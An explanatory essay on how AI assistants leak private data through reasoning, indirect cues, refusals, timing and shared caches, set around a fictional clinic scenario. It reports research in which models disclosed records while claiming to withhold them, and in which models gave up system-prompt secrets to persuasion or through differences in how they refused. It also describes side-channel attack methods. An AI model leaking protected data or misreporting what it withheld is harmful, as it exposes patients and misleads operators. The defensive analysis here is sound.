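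In *Leaky Thoughts*, Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) gave models a user's profile and asked whether to share an item such as the user's age when booking a restaurant table. They told the models to write placeholders instead of real values in their reasoning. Seven of the eight reasoning models did so in about 1% of cases or fewer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 5%. Depending on the model, 19% to 78% of the reasoning texts contained real personal data. The researchers attribute most of this to simple recall, meaning that a model deciding whether to reveal an age tends to write the age down first. When they forced three of the models to reason for six times as long, the final answers leaked less personal data but the reasoning leaked more.

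Otroshi Shahreza found the same with other people's records. Among replies whose reasoning finished within the length limit, the share with protected data in the reasoning but not in the answer ranged from 3% for Gemma 4 31B to 49% for the reasoning version of Olmo 3.1 32B. That Olmo model, which often recognised a correction as a disclosure, usually wrote out the true number while explaining why it should withhold it. When the user had asked only about something like the deadline for a form, the smaller Olmo model copied other people's data into its reasoning in up to 32% of cases. Instructing the models not to repeat personal data in their reasoning did not significantly reduce the problem in any of them.

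Alder House can deal with part of this by never sending the reasoning to the requester, and it should protect its logs as carefully as the records. It also has to keep old reasoning out of later turns, because a few models repeated information there that they had earlier withheld. Hiding the reasoning doesn't prevent leaks through a computed answer, because Paul still receives the answer.

### Cues in ordinary messages

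In all these tests, someone asks for data about another person that they aren't allowed to have. An assistant can also reveal a fact that nobody asked for. Suppose Nora has her own personal assistant, which can read her calendar and notes, and Paul invites the team to lunch on Tuesday. The assistant accepts for her, says she will come straight from an appointment across town, and asks for a table away from the bar. Paul may now suspect something about Nora, even though he asked nothing improper and has no account at Alder House.

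In October 2026, Huang, Fu and colleagues measured leaks of this kind in *InferPriv*. They invented ten people and gave the assistant 27 statements about each person's work, hobbies, purchases and so on as its memory. They then added three records pointing to one of ten sensitive attributes, including type 1 diabetes, pregnancy, insomnia, Judaism and financial distress. The assistant had to answer one of ten routine messages, such as one from a colleague booking hotel rooms. The researchers removed implausible combinations, such as pregnancy for a man, which left 950 instances. They counted leaks only where the assistant could do the task without acting on the sensitive records, which was true of 98 of the 100 pairings of attribute and task.

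Another model played the recipient. It saw only the reply and made up to three guesses about the sender's private attributes. Since a guess can be right by luck, or because of something in the rest of the memory, the researchers repeated every case without the sensitive records as a control. The assistant wrote five replies in each condition, and the leakage rate is

average of (R − C),

where R is 1 if the recipient named the attribute from at least one of the five replies written with the sensitive records, and 0 otherwise, and C is the same for the five control replies. A direct leak means that at least one of the five replies written with the records contained the attribute's name or a listed synonym.

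The researchers ran each model with an ordinary prompt and with one that told it not to overshare sensitive information.

| Model | Direct, ordinary prompt | Inferential, ordinary prompt | Direct, privacy prompt | Inferential, privacy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol (OpenAI) | 10% | 41% | 0% | 25% |
| Sonnet 5.5 (Anthropic) | 5% | 26% | 1% | 16% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 4% | 19% | 0% | 16% |
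| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 34% | 56% | 3% | 27% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) | 55% | 61% | 15% | 37% |

With the privacy prompt, the first three models almost never named the attribute, but the recipient could work it out in 16% to 25% of cases. These models are much stronger than the ones in the study of confidentiality rules, so the problem isn't confined to small or old systems. More reasoning didn't solve it either. With the ordinary prompt, raising GPT-6.1 Sol's reasoning effort from low to high cut direct leaks from 18% to 5%, but the recipient still identified the attribute on the first guess in 35% of cases, down from 42%.

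Most of the cues came from help the task didn't require. In one case, a woman with diabetes was going to a conference, and her assistant asked the hotel for a refrigerator suitable for storing insulin. The recipient's first guess was diabetes, while in the control runs it guessed only that she was a vegetarian. The assistant could have asked whether the room had a refrigerator without mentioning insulin.

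That example also shows that the line between direct and inferential leakage depends on a word list. "Insulin" wasn't on the list for diabetes, and a reply saying that someone keeps kosher counted only as a cue to Judaism, although most readers would take either as a plain statement of the person's condition or religion. Other cues are ambiguous. A request for alcohol-free drinks pointed to pregnancy in some replies and to Islam in others, and Paul might read it as a sign of addiction treatment. In terms of the likelihood ratio, the request makes each of these explanations more probable but doesn't establish which is correct.

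The rates probably overstate what a typical recipient would learn. A hotel clerk sees one reply instead of five and, unlike the guessing model, hasn't been told to look for private attributes. But a manager who already suspects something needs only a little evidence to be convinced. The privacy prompt lowered the rates for every model, and replies met the user's real requirements at most about two percentage points less often. Huang and colleagues suggest giving the assistant only the memories that a task needs. For Nora's lunch invitation, that would be the hours when she is free.

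### Free and taken appointments

Appointment times can also reveal private information, even when an answer omits what the appointments are for. *Capable but Careless* (2026), a study of AI agents that operate a computer for their user, includes a calendar with an oncology appointment, a harassment complaint and an interview with a competitor. A colleague wants to know when the user is busy. In one run that the study prints as a good example, Claude Opus 4.7 listed six blocks of time without saying what they were for, and the judge found no leak. That verdict is sensible, since the colleague needed the times. However, in *Calendar Availability*, an internet standard for sharing such data, Daboo and Douglass (2016) warn that free and busy periods alone can let an attacker infer where someone is or how active they are. The standard therefore requires calendar systems to show these periods only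 to authorised users.

*CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tried to measure how much AI agents reveal without disclosing protected text. Five agents, each with a private calendar of 16 slots, had to arrange five meetings by exchanging messages. After each meeting, the researchers asked every agent how its beliefs about the others' calendars had changed, and counted the changes towards the truth. No agent in the main runs revealed what an event was about, but the others still learned which slots were taken. On average, they learned the equivalent of 3.5 to 19 slots per agent per game, depending on the model and setting, beyond an allowance of five for the communication that scheduling needs.

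The researchers also ran conventional scheduling programs on the same tasks. The most private one leaked nothing by their measure but booked fewer than half of the meetings, while a program that sent the organiser a full list of costs for every slot booked them all.

Alder House has the same difficulty, because its assistant must tell new patients which times are free. Suppose the clinic has one doctor and Paul thinks there is a 10% chance that Nora has the 10:40 slot on Tuesday. He asks for that time and learns that it is taken. If 70% of slots are taken anyway, the likelihood ratio is 1 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.4, and his estimate rises only to 14%. If the slot had been free, he would have known that she didn't have it.

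Paul learns more from a change, as in the earlier example, where the slot disappeared soon after Nora asked for the morning off. If that sequence is ten times as likely when Nora made the booking as when someone else did, Paul's estimate that she booked it rises from 10% to 53%. As her manager, he could even call a compulsory meeting for Tuesday morning and see whether the slot reopens. The assistant's replies never mention Nora, and it needs only a list of free times to produce them, not her record. Limiting that list to authorised users, as the calendar standard requires, doesn't keep Paul out, because the clinic has to let strangers book.

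## Can a refusal give away what it protects?

A refusal can leak information if it depends on the record, as with "I can't discuss that patient" at Alder House. An operator who makes the assistant refuse more often to stop its answers from leaking may therefore create another leak. Database researchers encountered this problem decades ago in systems that answer questions about groups of people while keeping each person's figures secret. They call the software that decides which questions to answer an auditor.

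### The highest of three

Suppose an employer's assistant gives figures about groups of employees but must never let anyone work out one person's figure. Paul asks for the highest number of sick days among Ana, Ben and Cleo, and learns that it is 30. He then asks for the highest number among Ana and Ben alone.

If the maximum for Ana and Ben is also 30, the assistant can safely say so. Paul can't tell whether Ana or Ben has the 30 days, and Cleo could have any number up to 30. If the maximum is lower, say 12, giving it would show that Cleo has 30, so the assistant refuses. But Paul can work out that it refuses only in that case, so the refusal hides the 12 but reveals Cleo's 30, which it was meant to protect. In general, if max(a, b, c) = M and the assistant refuses to give max(a, b) only when the answer would expose c, a refusal means that c = M.

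Shmatikov's university lecture slides, *Query Auditing*, give another example. A requester learns that three people's values add up to 15, then asks for the highest. The answer would reveal a particular person's value only if all three were 5, so the requester can infer from a refusal that all three are 5.

In the other, the values lie between 0 and 100, and the auditor must not let anyone narrow a value down to a range one point wide. It refuses to give the sum of the first two values. It does this only if both lie between 0 and 1 or both lie between 99 and 100, because only then would the sum narrow them to such a range. The requester next asks for the sum of the second and third values and gets 50, which rules out a second value of 99 or more. The first two values must therefore lie between 0 and 1, and the third between 49 and 50. The auditor released only the number 50, which would have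 revealed very little without the earlier refusal.

### Deciding without looking at the data

An auditor can check a finished list of questions and answers for leaks, or it can decide about each question as it arrives. Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim (2005), in *Simulatable auditing*, showed that a method for the first task can't be reused directly for the second, because it doesn't account for what refusals reveal. They proposed that the auditor should decide using only the earlier questions, their answers and the new question, all of which the requester already has. The requester could then run the same procedure and predict the decision, so they call such an auditor simulatable.

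For the sick days, the procedure works as follows. The auditor considers every set of values that fits the answers given so far. For each set, it works out what the answer to the new question would be and whether that answer would expose anyone's value. If any of the sets leads to an exposure, the auditor refuses, and otherwise it looks up the real answer and gives it. In symbols, the decision is a function

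h(q₁, …, qₙ, a₁, …, aₙ, qₙ₊₁)

of the past questions q, the past answers a and the new question. The database D doesn't appear in it. Two databases that would have produced the same answers so far therefore lead to the same decision, and a refusal has a likelihood ratio of 1 between them.

This protection makes the auditor refuse some harmless questions. Once Paul knows that the highest of the three figures is 30, the assistant must refuse his question about Ana and Ben even if the answer is 30. In the example with the total of 15, it must always refuse to name the highest value, because in one unlikely case the answer would reveal every value. Later work tried to extend this protection to more kinds of question. For instance, *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* proposes a method that handles a mix of sums, maximums, minimums and other statistics.

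A system can make the same mistake when it limits how sure a requester may become, instead of forbidding only certainty. The slides for *Dynamic Enforcement of Knowledge Based Security Policies* describe a rule that rejects a question if the answer would leave the requester more than 15% sure of the true value. Suppose Paul asks a question whose answer would break the limit only if Nora is 24. The system rejects the question if she is 24 and answers it otherwise, so Paul can infer her exact age from a rejection. The slides propose checking the limit for every possible value, not just the true one.

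An assistant that refuses every question about another person's diagnosis reveals nothing about the record by refusing, since anyone can predict the refusal from the question and the login. If it refuses only when the record contains a sensitive diagnosis, the refusal reveals that the record contains one.

### Refusing or lying

A system could also hide a fact by giving a false answer instead of refusing, and database theorists have compared the two approaches since the 1980s. *Answering Queries Without Revealing Secrets* (Sicherman, de Jonge and van de Riet, 1983) found that some rules for refusing are safe only if the requester doesn't know what the system is keeping secret. At Alder House, Paul can easily guess what is secret, so the clinic needs a rule that is safe even if he knows.

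Under such a rule, the system refuses a yes-or-no question if either "yes" or "no" would expose a secret, regardless of which is true. As with simulatable auditing, the system therefore refuses some questions whose true answers would have been harmless.

A system that lies never has to refuse, but its answers must be consistent. Suppose Alder House treats only alcohol and drug addiction, and Paul already knows that Nora is a patient. He asks whether she is there for alcohol, then whether she is there for drugs, and the assistant says no both times. At least one answer must be false. To avoid this contradiction, the system must also protect the statement that she is there for alcohol or drugs. That means denying that she is a patient at all, but Paul already knows that she is.

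Joachim Biskup and Piero Bonatti analysed this difficulty in *Lying versus refusal for known potential secrets* (2001) and later combined lying and refusal in one system. The system lies if the truth would expose a secret and the lie wouldn't, and refuses if both would. It would refuse Paul's first question, because "yes" points to alcohol and "no" points to drugs. It refuses less often than a system that only refuses, and it doesn't have to protect every "or" statement.

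These results cover what a requester can deduce, but not the harm a false answer can do. If Nora's sister has agreed to drive her to the clinic and the assistant says that Nora has no appointment, Nora may miss it. Patients who hear about this would also have reason to doubt what the assistant tells them about their own bookings. Alder House can avoid both problems with its neutral sentence about helping people only with their own appointments, which is true whoever asks.

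### Models that check the record first

An operator can write a fixed rule that ignores the record, but a language model that has the record in its context may read it before deciding whether to refuse. Otroshi Shahreza found this behaviour in the Qwen3 models with the paired records described earlier. When the user asked about a mental-health diagnosis, Qwen3 32B answered "no" for the record listing HIV and refused for the one listing bipolar disorder. It had looked up the diagnosis in its reasoning before deciding to decline.

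The table shows how often five of the models refused this question, across 90 scenarios with a psychiatric diagnosis and the same 90 without one. The psychiatric diagnoses included alcohol dependence.

| Model | Reasoning off, diagnosis | Reasoning off, no diagnosis | Reasoning on, diagnosis | Reasoning on, no diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 12% | 10% | 75% | 25% |
| Qwen3 8B | 7% | 4% | 30% | 7% |
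| Olmo 3.1 32B | 11% | 10% | 85% | 73% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 98% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Apertus 8B | 0% | 0% | 1% | 1% |

Qwen3 32B's refusals revealed almost nothing when reasoning was off. With reasoning on, a refusal would raise Paul's suspicion from 10% to 25%, as calculated earlier, and any other reply would lower it to about 4% before he considers the reply's content. The smaller Qwen3 model refused much less often, but each refusal was stronger evidence. Its refusals had a likelihood ratio of about 4.3, which would raise a 10% suspicion to 32%. The ratio for Olmo's refusals was only about 1.2.

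The refusals of Gemma 4 31B and Apertus 8B carried no information, for opposite reasons. Apertus hardly ever refused, and with reasoning on it usually gave the right answer, so it leaked the diagnosis directly. Gemma refused everyone, but in a separate test it shared data correctly. The confidentiality rule in that test allowed a person's registered representative to receive that person's data, and with reasoning on, Gemma gave the data to every registered representative and nobody else.

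Qwen3 32B refuses most often when the information is most sensitive, so a refusal can reveal that a person has something to hide. An operator who read only those refusals could easily mistake them for good judgement. The leak is visible only when the operator compares them with the model's replies about people who have nothing to hide.

### Asking a model to repeat a list

A model can also reveal a secret by declining a task that has nothing to do with disclosure. In *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) put a random code of 16 letters and digits into the system prompt and told each model never to reveal it or confirm or deny guesses. They used various persuasion techniques to get the code out of 296 of the 363 models in their main study. During that work, they began to wonder whether the way a model refused could also reveal something about the code.

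Three models were asked to repeat a list of random three-character strings. In one version, the list also included the first three characters of the code. In another, it included the same characters with the capital letter changed to lower case. Each version was run 20 times.

| Model | Refusals, random strings only | Refusals, with the fragment | Refusals, with the fragment in lower case |
|---|---|---|---|
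| MiMo-V2.6-Pro (Xiaomi) | 0% | 40% | 15% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The first two models refused only when the list contained something resembling part of the code. DeepSeek even refused when the list had the right capital letter but not when it had the wrong one. MiMo sometimes repeated the list without the fragment and explained that the missing item overlapped with confidential information, which confirmed the guess. DeepSeek gave no such explanation, but its refusals also confirmed the guess.

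Both models were apparently trying to follow the instruction to protect the code. Gemini repeated the whole list, which revealed nothing in this test because the requester had supplied every string in it. Consistently refusing to repeat any such list would have been equally safe.

With only 20 runs per version, the exact strength of the evidence is uncertain. A model that refused ordinary lists 14% of the time would still have no refusals in 20 runs about 5% of the time. Even if the true rate were 14%, and assuming the 40% and 50% rates are accurate, a refusal would have a likelihood ratio of about 3 for MiMo and 3.6 for DeepSeek.

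This difference would let an attacker test the code in pieces. There are 62¹⁶ possible codes of this length, or about 5 × 10²⁸, far too many to guess. But there are only 62³ = 238,328 possible three-character strings, and an attacker could cover them all in about 9,200 requests, each listing 26 strings. After finding one fragment, the attacker would have just 62 candidates for the next character. This assumes that models respond to other fragments as they did to the first three characters, which Serpa and colleagues didn't test. The attacker would also have to repeat the lists, since neither model refused every time.

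A patient's record has far fewer possible values than a random code. If the assistant at Alder House refused to repeat a list of diagnoses only when it included Nora's, Paul would need to try very few lists to find hers.

### Refusals that quote the secret

Some refusals contain the secret itself. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Subjects, Not Authors*, tested AI agents that handle trade documents such as customs declarations. They put protected values into the model's context, told the model not to disclose them, and gave it tasks designed to draw them out. The final answer contained a protected value in 52 of 895 trials. In 27 of these, the model declined the request but quoted the value while doing so, and in the other 25 it complied.

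An evaluation that counted every refusal as a success would have reported 25 leaks instead of 52, a rate of 2.8% instead of 5.8%. The pattern held in both versions of the study, which Lee and Lee repeated after finding that some of the original trials had received unintended background information. In the first version, 24 of the 39 leaking replies were refusals. The leaks came mainly from a few of the nine model configurations, and three never leaked.

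Otroshi Shahreza found similar replies. In 7% of the replies where the two released Apertus models gave away a record in response to a false value, they first refused and then supplied the true value. In the tests with registered representatives, some had access to administrative data but not to health data. Qwen3 32B, with reasoning on, still told 59% of these representatives the diagnosis, in most cases while stating that it was withholding the diagnosis.

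Some refusals contain the protected information, probably because the model describes exactly what it can't share. These are the easiest leaking refusals to catch, because a filter can find the protected text. But the filter's replacement reply must not reveal protected information too.

### "Neither confirm nor deny"

Government agencies have had to solve the same problem. Under the US Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to request government records, an agency may sometimes reply that it can neither confirm nor deny that any records exist. Lawyers call this a Glomar response, after the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship the CIA used to try to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. A journalist asked for records about the CIA's efforts to discourage press coverage of the project, and the CIA refused to say whether it had any. In *Phillippi v. CIA* (1976), a federal appeals court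 accepted that an agency could reply this way, but required it to give a public justification in as much detail as possible.

The reply works only if the agency also uses it when it has no records. If Alder House gives a "neither confirm nor deny" reply about every patient and about a share s of the non-patients callers ask about, and truthfully says that the rest aren't patients, the reply's likelihood ratio is 1/s. When s is 100%, the ratio is 1 and Paul's 10% suspicion that Nora is a patient stays at 10%. His suspicion rises to 18% when s is 50%, and to 53% when s is 10%. If the clinic gives the reply only about patients, s is zero and the reply proves that Nora is a patient.

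Staff may find it hard to keep s at 100%, because a truthful "no" seems kind and harmless, as when a receptionist tells a worried parent that their daughter isn't a patient. But each such answer makes the guarded reply more revealing for everyone who is a patient. Staff also can't reserve the guarded reply for suspicious callers unless they identify those callers without looking at the record.

The US rule on addiction-treatment records, 42 CFR 2.13(c), similarly lets staff describe its restrictions only in general terms. A general description is true whether or not the person asked about is a patient, so staff can give it to any caller. But the rule is meant to protect patients, and it doesn't expressly forbid staff from telling a caller that someone is not a patient. If a clinic did this for every non-patient and gave the general description for everyone else, its replies would reveal who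 its patients are, even though each reply looks acceptable alone.

A general hospital can make the same mistake in a subtler way. It may acknowledge patients who aren't on its addiction ward, but if its assistant becomes guarded only about those who are, a caller can tell which ward someone is on. To prevent this, the hospital has to give the guarded reply about everyone, or about enough other people, including some who aren't there.

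American agencies have also considered giving false replies. The Freedom of Information Act excludes a few kinds of law-enforcement and national-security records entirely. In 2011 the Justice Department proposed a regulation requiring its offices to respond as if such records did not exist. Critics objected that this would authorise the government to lie, and the department withdrew the proposal. The department now tells requesters, in a standard notice, that excluded records are possible and that the notice doesn't indicate whether any exist.

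Alder House could do the same by having ordinary software answer every question about somebody else's appointments with one fixed sentence. If a language model wrote each reply with the record in its context, the wording could vary with the record. Nora's sister would also get the fixed sentence when she asks what time to pick Nora up, unless Nora had already given the clinic permission to tell her.

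## What can be learned from how long an answer takes?

The timing of Alder House's fixed sentence can still reveal that Nora's name is on record. In the earlier example, the sentence took a second longer for her name than for an unknown one. Timing is a side channel, a way for information to escape other than through the stated content of a reply. It reveals protected data only if the work done to produce the reply depends on that data.

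### Where the delay comes from

Much of the variation in an assistant's reply times comes from long questions, other users and poor connections. These delays make timing noisier, but Paul can't learn anything about Nora from them. Six other sources of delay can vary with protected data, depending on how the operator builds the system.

| Source of delay | When it depends on protected data |
|---|---|
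| Refusing early, without a lookup | Only if the decision to refuse early uses the record. A rule based on the login and the question doesn't. |
| Extra tool calls (requests to other programs) | If finding an entry for Nora makes the assistant fetch her calendar too |
| Longer retrieved text | If the software loads Nora's file, since a long file takes longer to process than a short one |
| Longer reasoning | If the model has her record and deliberates about what it may disclose |
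| A second safety check | If it runs only when patient data appears in the context or the draft reply |
| Reuse of cached computation | If somebody else has recently sent the same text |

Reasoning can make a large difference to response time. A model that writes 50 tokens a second takes 0.8 seconds longer to reply if it reasons for 40 more tokens, even if the user never sees them. Qwen3 32B, which looked up a person's diagnosis before deciding whether to refuse, might well reason for longer about some diagnoses than others.

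Two kinds of observer can exploit such delays. The first is a user like Paul, who chooses his own questions, reads and times the replies, and can repeat a test. The second is an eavesdropper, such as an internet provider or someone on the same Wi-Fi network, who watches Nora's conversation. Encryption hides the words from the eavesdropper, but not the size and arrival time of each packet. Enforcing access rules before the lookup stops Paul but not the eavesdropper, because Nora is allowed to see her own record and her replies are supposed to depend on it.

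### A stopwatch on the login page

Bortz, Boneh and Nandy (2007), in *Exposing Private Information by Timing Web Applications*, studied login pages that gave the same error message whether or not an account existed. Many sites ran different code in the two cases, so their response times differed. On two popular sites, the researchers could tell valid from invalid email addresses more than 95% of the time.

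They made ten attempts per address and kept the fastest. Network and server delays can only add to the response time, so the fastest attempt usually contains the least noise.

The same method could count hidden items. A photo-sharing program called Gallery checked every album on a site but displayed only the public ones, so each private album made the response take slightly longer. The fastest of 20 response times was enough to work out exactly how many albums a site had, even though visitors could see only one. This required a fast connection to the server because the differences in time were so small.

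### How many timings does Paul need?

Suppose Paul compares the assistant's replies about Nora with its replies about a name he has invented. Suppose also that reply times for each name have a standard deviation of 200 milliseconds (ms), a measure of how widely they scatter around their average. If Paul takes n timings for each name, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of

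200 × √(2/n) ms,

which is the typical size of the error that chance introduces. To be fairly confident that a difference is real, he might want it to be three times the standard error. For a true difference of d ms, that requires

n = 2 × (3 × 200 / d)².

If answers about registered names take 40 ms longer, Paul needs 450 timings for each name. If they take 800 ms longer, the formula gives 1.1, so two timings are enough.

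With a limit of twenty questions a day, Paul would need 45 days to detect the small difference and less than a day to detect the large one. A rate limit is therefore useful only against small differences in timing.

The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, but Paul's first question may load Nora's record into fast memory and shorten later delays. He also has to know roughly how much the response times vary, which he can find out by timing questions about a few more invented names.

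### Finding hidden patients in a database

No published study appears to have measured whether a deployed AI assistant takes longer to reply when a record exists. The closest evidence comes from the databases that such assistants search. For *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control*, Espiritu and Cash (2026) built a test hospital database with a million invented patients and 10,000 clinics. Each doctor could see only patients at their own clinic, and the attacker was a doctor looking for patients at other clinics.

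The database software, PostgreSQL, can apply such a rule by first finding the rows that match a query, then checking whether the doctor may see each one. A query that matches nothing needs no check, so it finishes sooner than one that matches a hidden patient, although both return an empty result. The attacker compares how long a query takes with how long a similar query known to match nothing takes.

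The attacker guessed more accurately when the permission check involved more work. In one version, the database looked up the doctor's clinic in another table. With one timing of each kind of query, the attacker was right in almost every trial on a quiet server, and in 96% of trials when other users kept the processor 95% busy. In the other version, the database only read a stored setting, and the attacker was right 73% of the time on the quiet server and 50% on the busy one, which is no better than chance. Eight timings of each kind of query raised these figures to 96% and 60%.

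Distance didn't give much protection either. With the slower check, an attacker about 3,000 kilometres from the database who took a single timing of each kind was still right 99.8% of the time on a quiet server and 95% of the time at half load.

The attacker could also ask whether any patient's value fell within a range, so the halving method described earlier for birth dates also works here. Finding one social security number among a billion possibilities takes about 30 tests. The researchers recovered nearly all of the million numbers in two and a half hours, using 40 million queries.

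Paul couldn't do this so easily through a chat window. The simulated doctor wrote database queries directly, whereas Paul can trigger only the lookups that the assistant makes for him. Variation in the model's speed would also add noise to his timings. Espiritu and Cash acknowledge that rate limits and a busy system can make the attack harder too. They show that the database beneath an assistant can leak the existence of a record, but they don't show that someone could measure the leak through the assistant.

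### Caches shared between users

Researchers have measured timing leaks in language-model services by studying their prompt caches. A model has to process all the text in its context before it can write a reply. A prompt cache stores the results, so a later request that begins with the same text gets a faster reply because the model doesn't have to process that text again. If several users share the cache, a fast reply suggests that somebody else has recently sent the same text.

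*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 providers in September and October 2024. One account sent a long string of random letters, then another sent a string with the same first 95% and timed the reply. The researchers compared 250 such timings with 250 for entirely new strings. They detected caching at eight providers, seven of which shared at least one cache among all their customers. At least five providers made changes after they reported the problem.

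The method was fairly reliable for prompts of more than about 1,000 tokens, but its accuracy fell to chance as prompts became shorter. The attacker also can't average hundreds of timings for the same guess, because the first attempt may put the guessed text into the cache. Gu and colleagues were unable to reconstruct an unknown prompt one token at a time.

Separating caches by account does not always prevent leaks between customers. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in late 2025 and found no cache sharing between accounts that used them directly. But OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, by default sent its customers' requests under its own credentials. All of these customers therefore looked like one account to the providers, and one customer's text could speed up another's reply. At Fireworks, replies took 428 ms on average for new text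 and 386 ms for text that another OpenRouter customer had sent. At Groq, the timing results were inconclusive, but replies included the number of tokens that had come from the cache. The sharing disappeared when customers supplied their own credentials.

A clinic could easily create the same problem. If Alder House sends every user's questions through one account with its model provider, the provider's safeguards keep other companies out of the clinic's cache, but Paul and Nora still share it.

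The order of the context partly determines what Paul could learn from that cache. An ordinary prompt cache requires a match from the first token. If the clinic's software places each user's details before the documents it retrieves, Paul's and Nora's contexts diverge before the documents begin. *Agent-Assisted Side-Channel Attacks on Non-Prefix KV Cache in RAG* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the opening text didn't match, the timing difference for a correctly guessed document shrank from 17.68 ms to 0.06 ms, too little to detect. However, newer caches can reuse a document wherever it appears in the context, and the difference with one of these was about 104 ms in the same study. An operator who installs such a cache to save time could therefore reopen the leak.

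In *Where the Savings Go*, Sun and Xiao (2026) tested what an attacker might learn from response times, using a retrieval system over 48 Wikipedia articles on a server they ran themselves. The attacker had to work out which of four passages another user's question had retrieved first. The attacker was right 97% of the time when the server was idle and 85% when it was at half capacity, compared with 25% for guessing. At a hospital, the passage might be from a leaflet about alcohol withdrawal. From the cache alone, an attacker can tell only that somebody retrieved it, but the attacker in this test also knew when the other user had asked. Paul might know that too, if he can see Nora typing.

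Semantic caches pose a greater risk. They store finished answers and reuse them for questions with a similar meaning, so a matching question gets an answer in milliseconds, without running the model. In tests reported in *Mirage* (2026), attackers who timed an unprotected semantic cache succeeded 96% to 99% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. If patients shared such a cache, it could also give one patient an answer written for another.

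### Removing the requester's timing signal

Alder House can prevent most of these leaks by refusing Paul before it looks anything up, which also makes the refusal faster.

If the clinic can't avoid the lookup, it can hold every such refusal until a fixed time has passed. Bortz and colleagues built a web-server module that released data only at multiples of a chosen interval, such as 100 ms. This hides all timing differences if the interval is longer than the slowest case, but with a shorter interval the attacker still gets a coarser measurement. When a server sends a page in pieces, each piece must be delayed in the same way. If refusals at Alder House take between 0.5 and 1.8 seconds, releasing them all at two seconds removes the difference, but the fastest then take four times as long. Patients who ask about their own appointments don't have to wait, because their reply times are allowed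 to depend on their own records.

Random delays are a poor substitute because they slow everyone's replies and Paul can average them out. Suppose the clinic adds delays with a standard deviation of 400 ms to replies that already vary by 200 ms. The combined standard deviation is √(200² + 400²), or about 447 ms. Paul then needs at most five times as many timings per name. Detecting a 40 ms difference takes 2,250 timings instead of 450, and detecting an 800 ms difference takes six instead of two.

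Another option is to do the same amount of work whether or not a search finds anything. Espiritu and Cash describe an earlier proposal to run the permission check on a dummy record when a search finds nothing. This works for values that belong to at most one person, such as a patient number, but it slows down every search that finds nothing. For a value that many patients share, such as a postcode, every search would have to take as long as one that finds the largest possible number of records.

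The researchers' own remedy is to stop the database from searching other clinics' records. They sorted its indexes by clinic first, then rewrote the access rule so that the software could apply it during the search. The attacker's accuracy fell to between 49% and 53%, about the same as guessing. With only one of the two changes, the attacker was still right 100% of the time. The remedy slows searches by staff who are allowed to see every clinic's records, and it doesn't suit rules too complex to build into an index.

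Caches are harder to disguise. Gu and colleagues suggested delaying replies that use the cache until they take as long as the others, which would still save the provider some computing. Sun and Xiao showed that this fails because a server that finishes one request early starts the next one early, so every request waiting in the queue finishes sooner. On an idle server, skipping 1,024 cached tokens made all 16 requests behind the disguised one finish 68 to 69 ms sooner. An attacker can send some of those later requests and time them instead.

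The attacker's score is the chance of answering "cached" when the text is in the cache minus the chance of answering "cached" when it isn't. With the server at up to half capacity, a single attempt scored at least 0.98 out of 1 for texts of 256 tokens or more. Reducing the score to 0.1 on an idle server took random delays averaging between 0.15 and 4.9 seconds per reply, depending on how much time the cache saved.

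The defence in *Mirage* adds delays only when someone sends a burst of nearly identical questions about different people or things. In tests, it made attacks on the semantic cache no more accurate than guessing and delayed no ordinary traffic. But Paul may need only one question about Nora, which would not trigger the delays. Sun and Xiao also point out that an attacker can imitate the traffic of legitimate customers.

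Sun and Xiao recommend separate caches for people who shouldn't learn about each other. They prove that a user who can't detect other people's cached text at all can't benefit from it either, because the benefit is a faster reply, which the user could detect. Alder House would need a separate cache for each patient, so the clinic would have to tell the model server which requests belong together. Gu and colleagues expect per-user caches to keep most of the time savings, because different users rarely send prompts with long identical openings. Per-user caches would lose more of the savings at a clinic where every prompt begins with the same standing instructions. Each patient's first question would be slower, though later ones could reuse that patient's cache. On Sun and Xiao's hardware, the extra wait would be about 70 ms for 1,024 tokens of instructions and 300 ms for 4,096.

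### What an eavesdropper can see

Most assistants stream their replies, sending each piece of text as soon as the model has written it. Encryption barely changes the size of these pieces. Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues showed in *What Was Your Prompt?* (2024) that many assistants sent one token at a time, so packet sizes revealed each token's length in characters. The researchers trained a language model to turn these sequences of lengths back into sentences. It accurately reconstructed 27% of an assistant's responses and identified the topic of 53%.

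Some providers were already sending several tokens together, which hides each token's length. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether an eavesdropper could still recognise a conversation's topic. With a language model's help, they wrote 100 versions of a question about the legality of money laundering. They put each version to 28 commercial models 100 times, along with 11,716 unrelated questions, and recorded only the sizes and arrival times of the encrypted data in each reply. They then trained classifiers to pick out the money-laundering conversations and tested them on versions of the question not used in training.

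The classifiers were scored by average precision, which is high when a classifier finds most of the target conversations with few false alarms. Random guessing would score about 50%. The best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models, and 71% for the model that leaked least. Most of the information came from packet sizes. For Mistral Large, sizes alone gave a score of 100%, while arrival times alone gave at most 64%. Arrival times were more informative for some other models, with a score of 85% for GPT-4.1 nano on Microsoft's service.

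For 17 models, the researchers also projected that an eavesdropper could find a fifth of the conversations about money laundering without any false alarms, even if only about one conversation in 10,000 concerned that topic. Microsoft, where both researchers work, cautions that such figures are projections from limited data. A classifier that raises no false alarms in 11,716 unrelated conversations could still have a true false-alarm rate of about one in 4,000. At that rate, it would raise about 13 false alarms for every conversation it correctly identified. An eavesdropper who could watch the same person repeatedly would do better.

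The results predate the providers' fixes. By November 2025, OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft had introduced protections, while some other providers had declined to act or hadn't responded. OpenAI and Microsoft add random text of varying length to each piece of a reply, and Mistral does something similar. McDonald and Bar Or tested adding random text and two other protections on GPT-4o mini, which proved hard to protect.

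| Remedy | Score before | Score after | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | 97.5% | 92.9% | More data |
| Sending five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in bursts |
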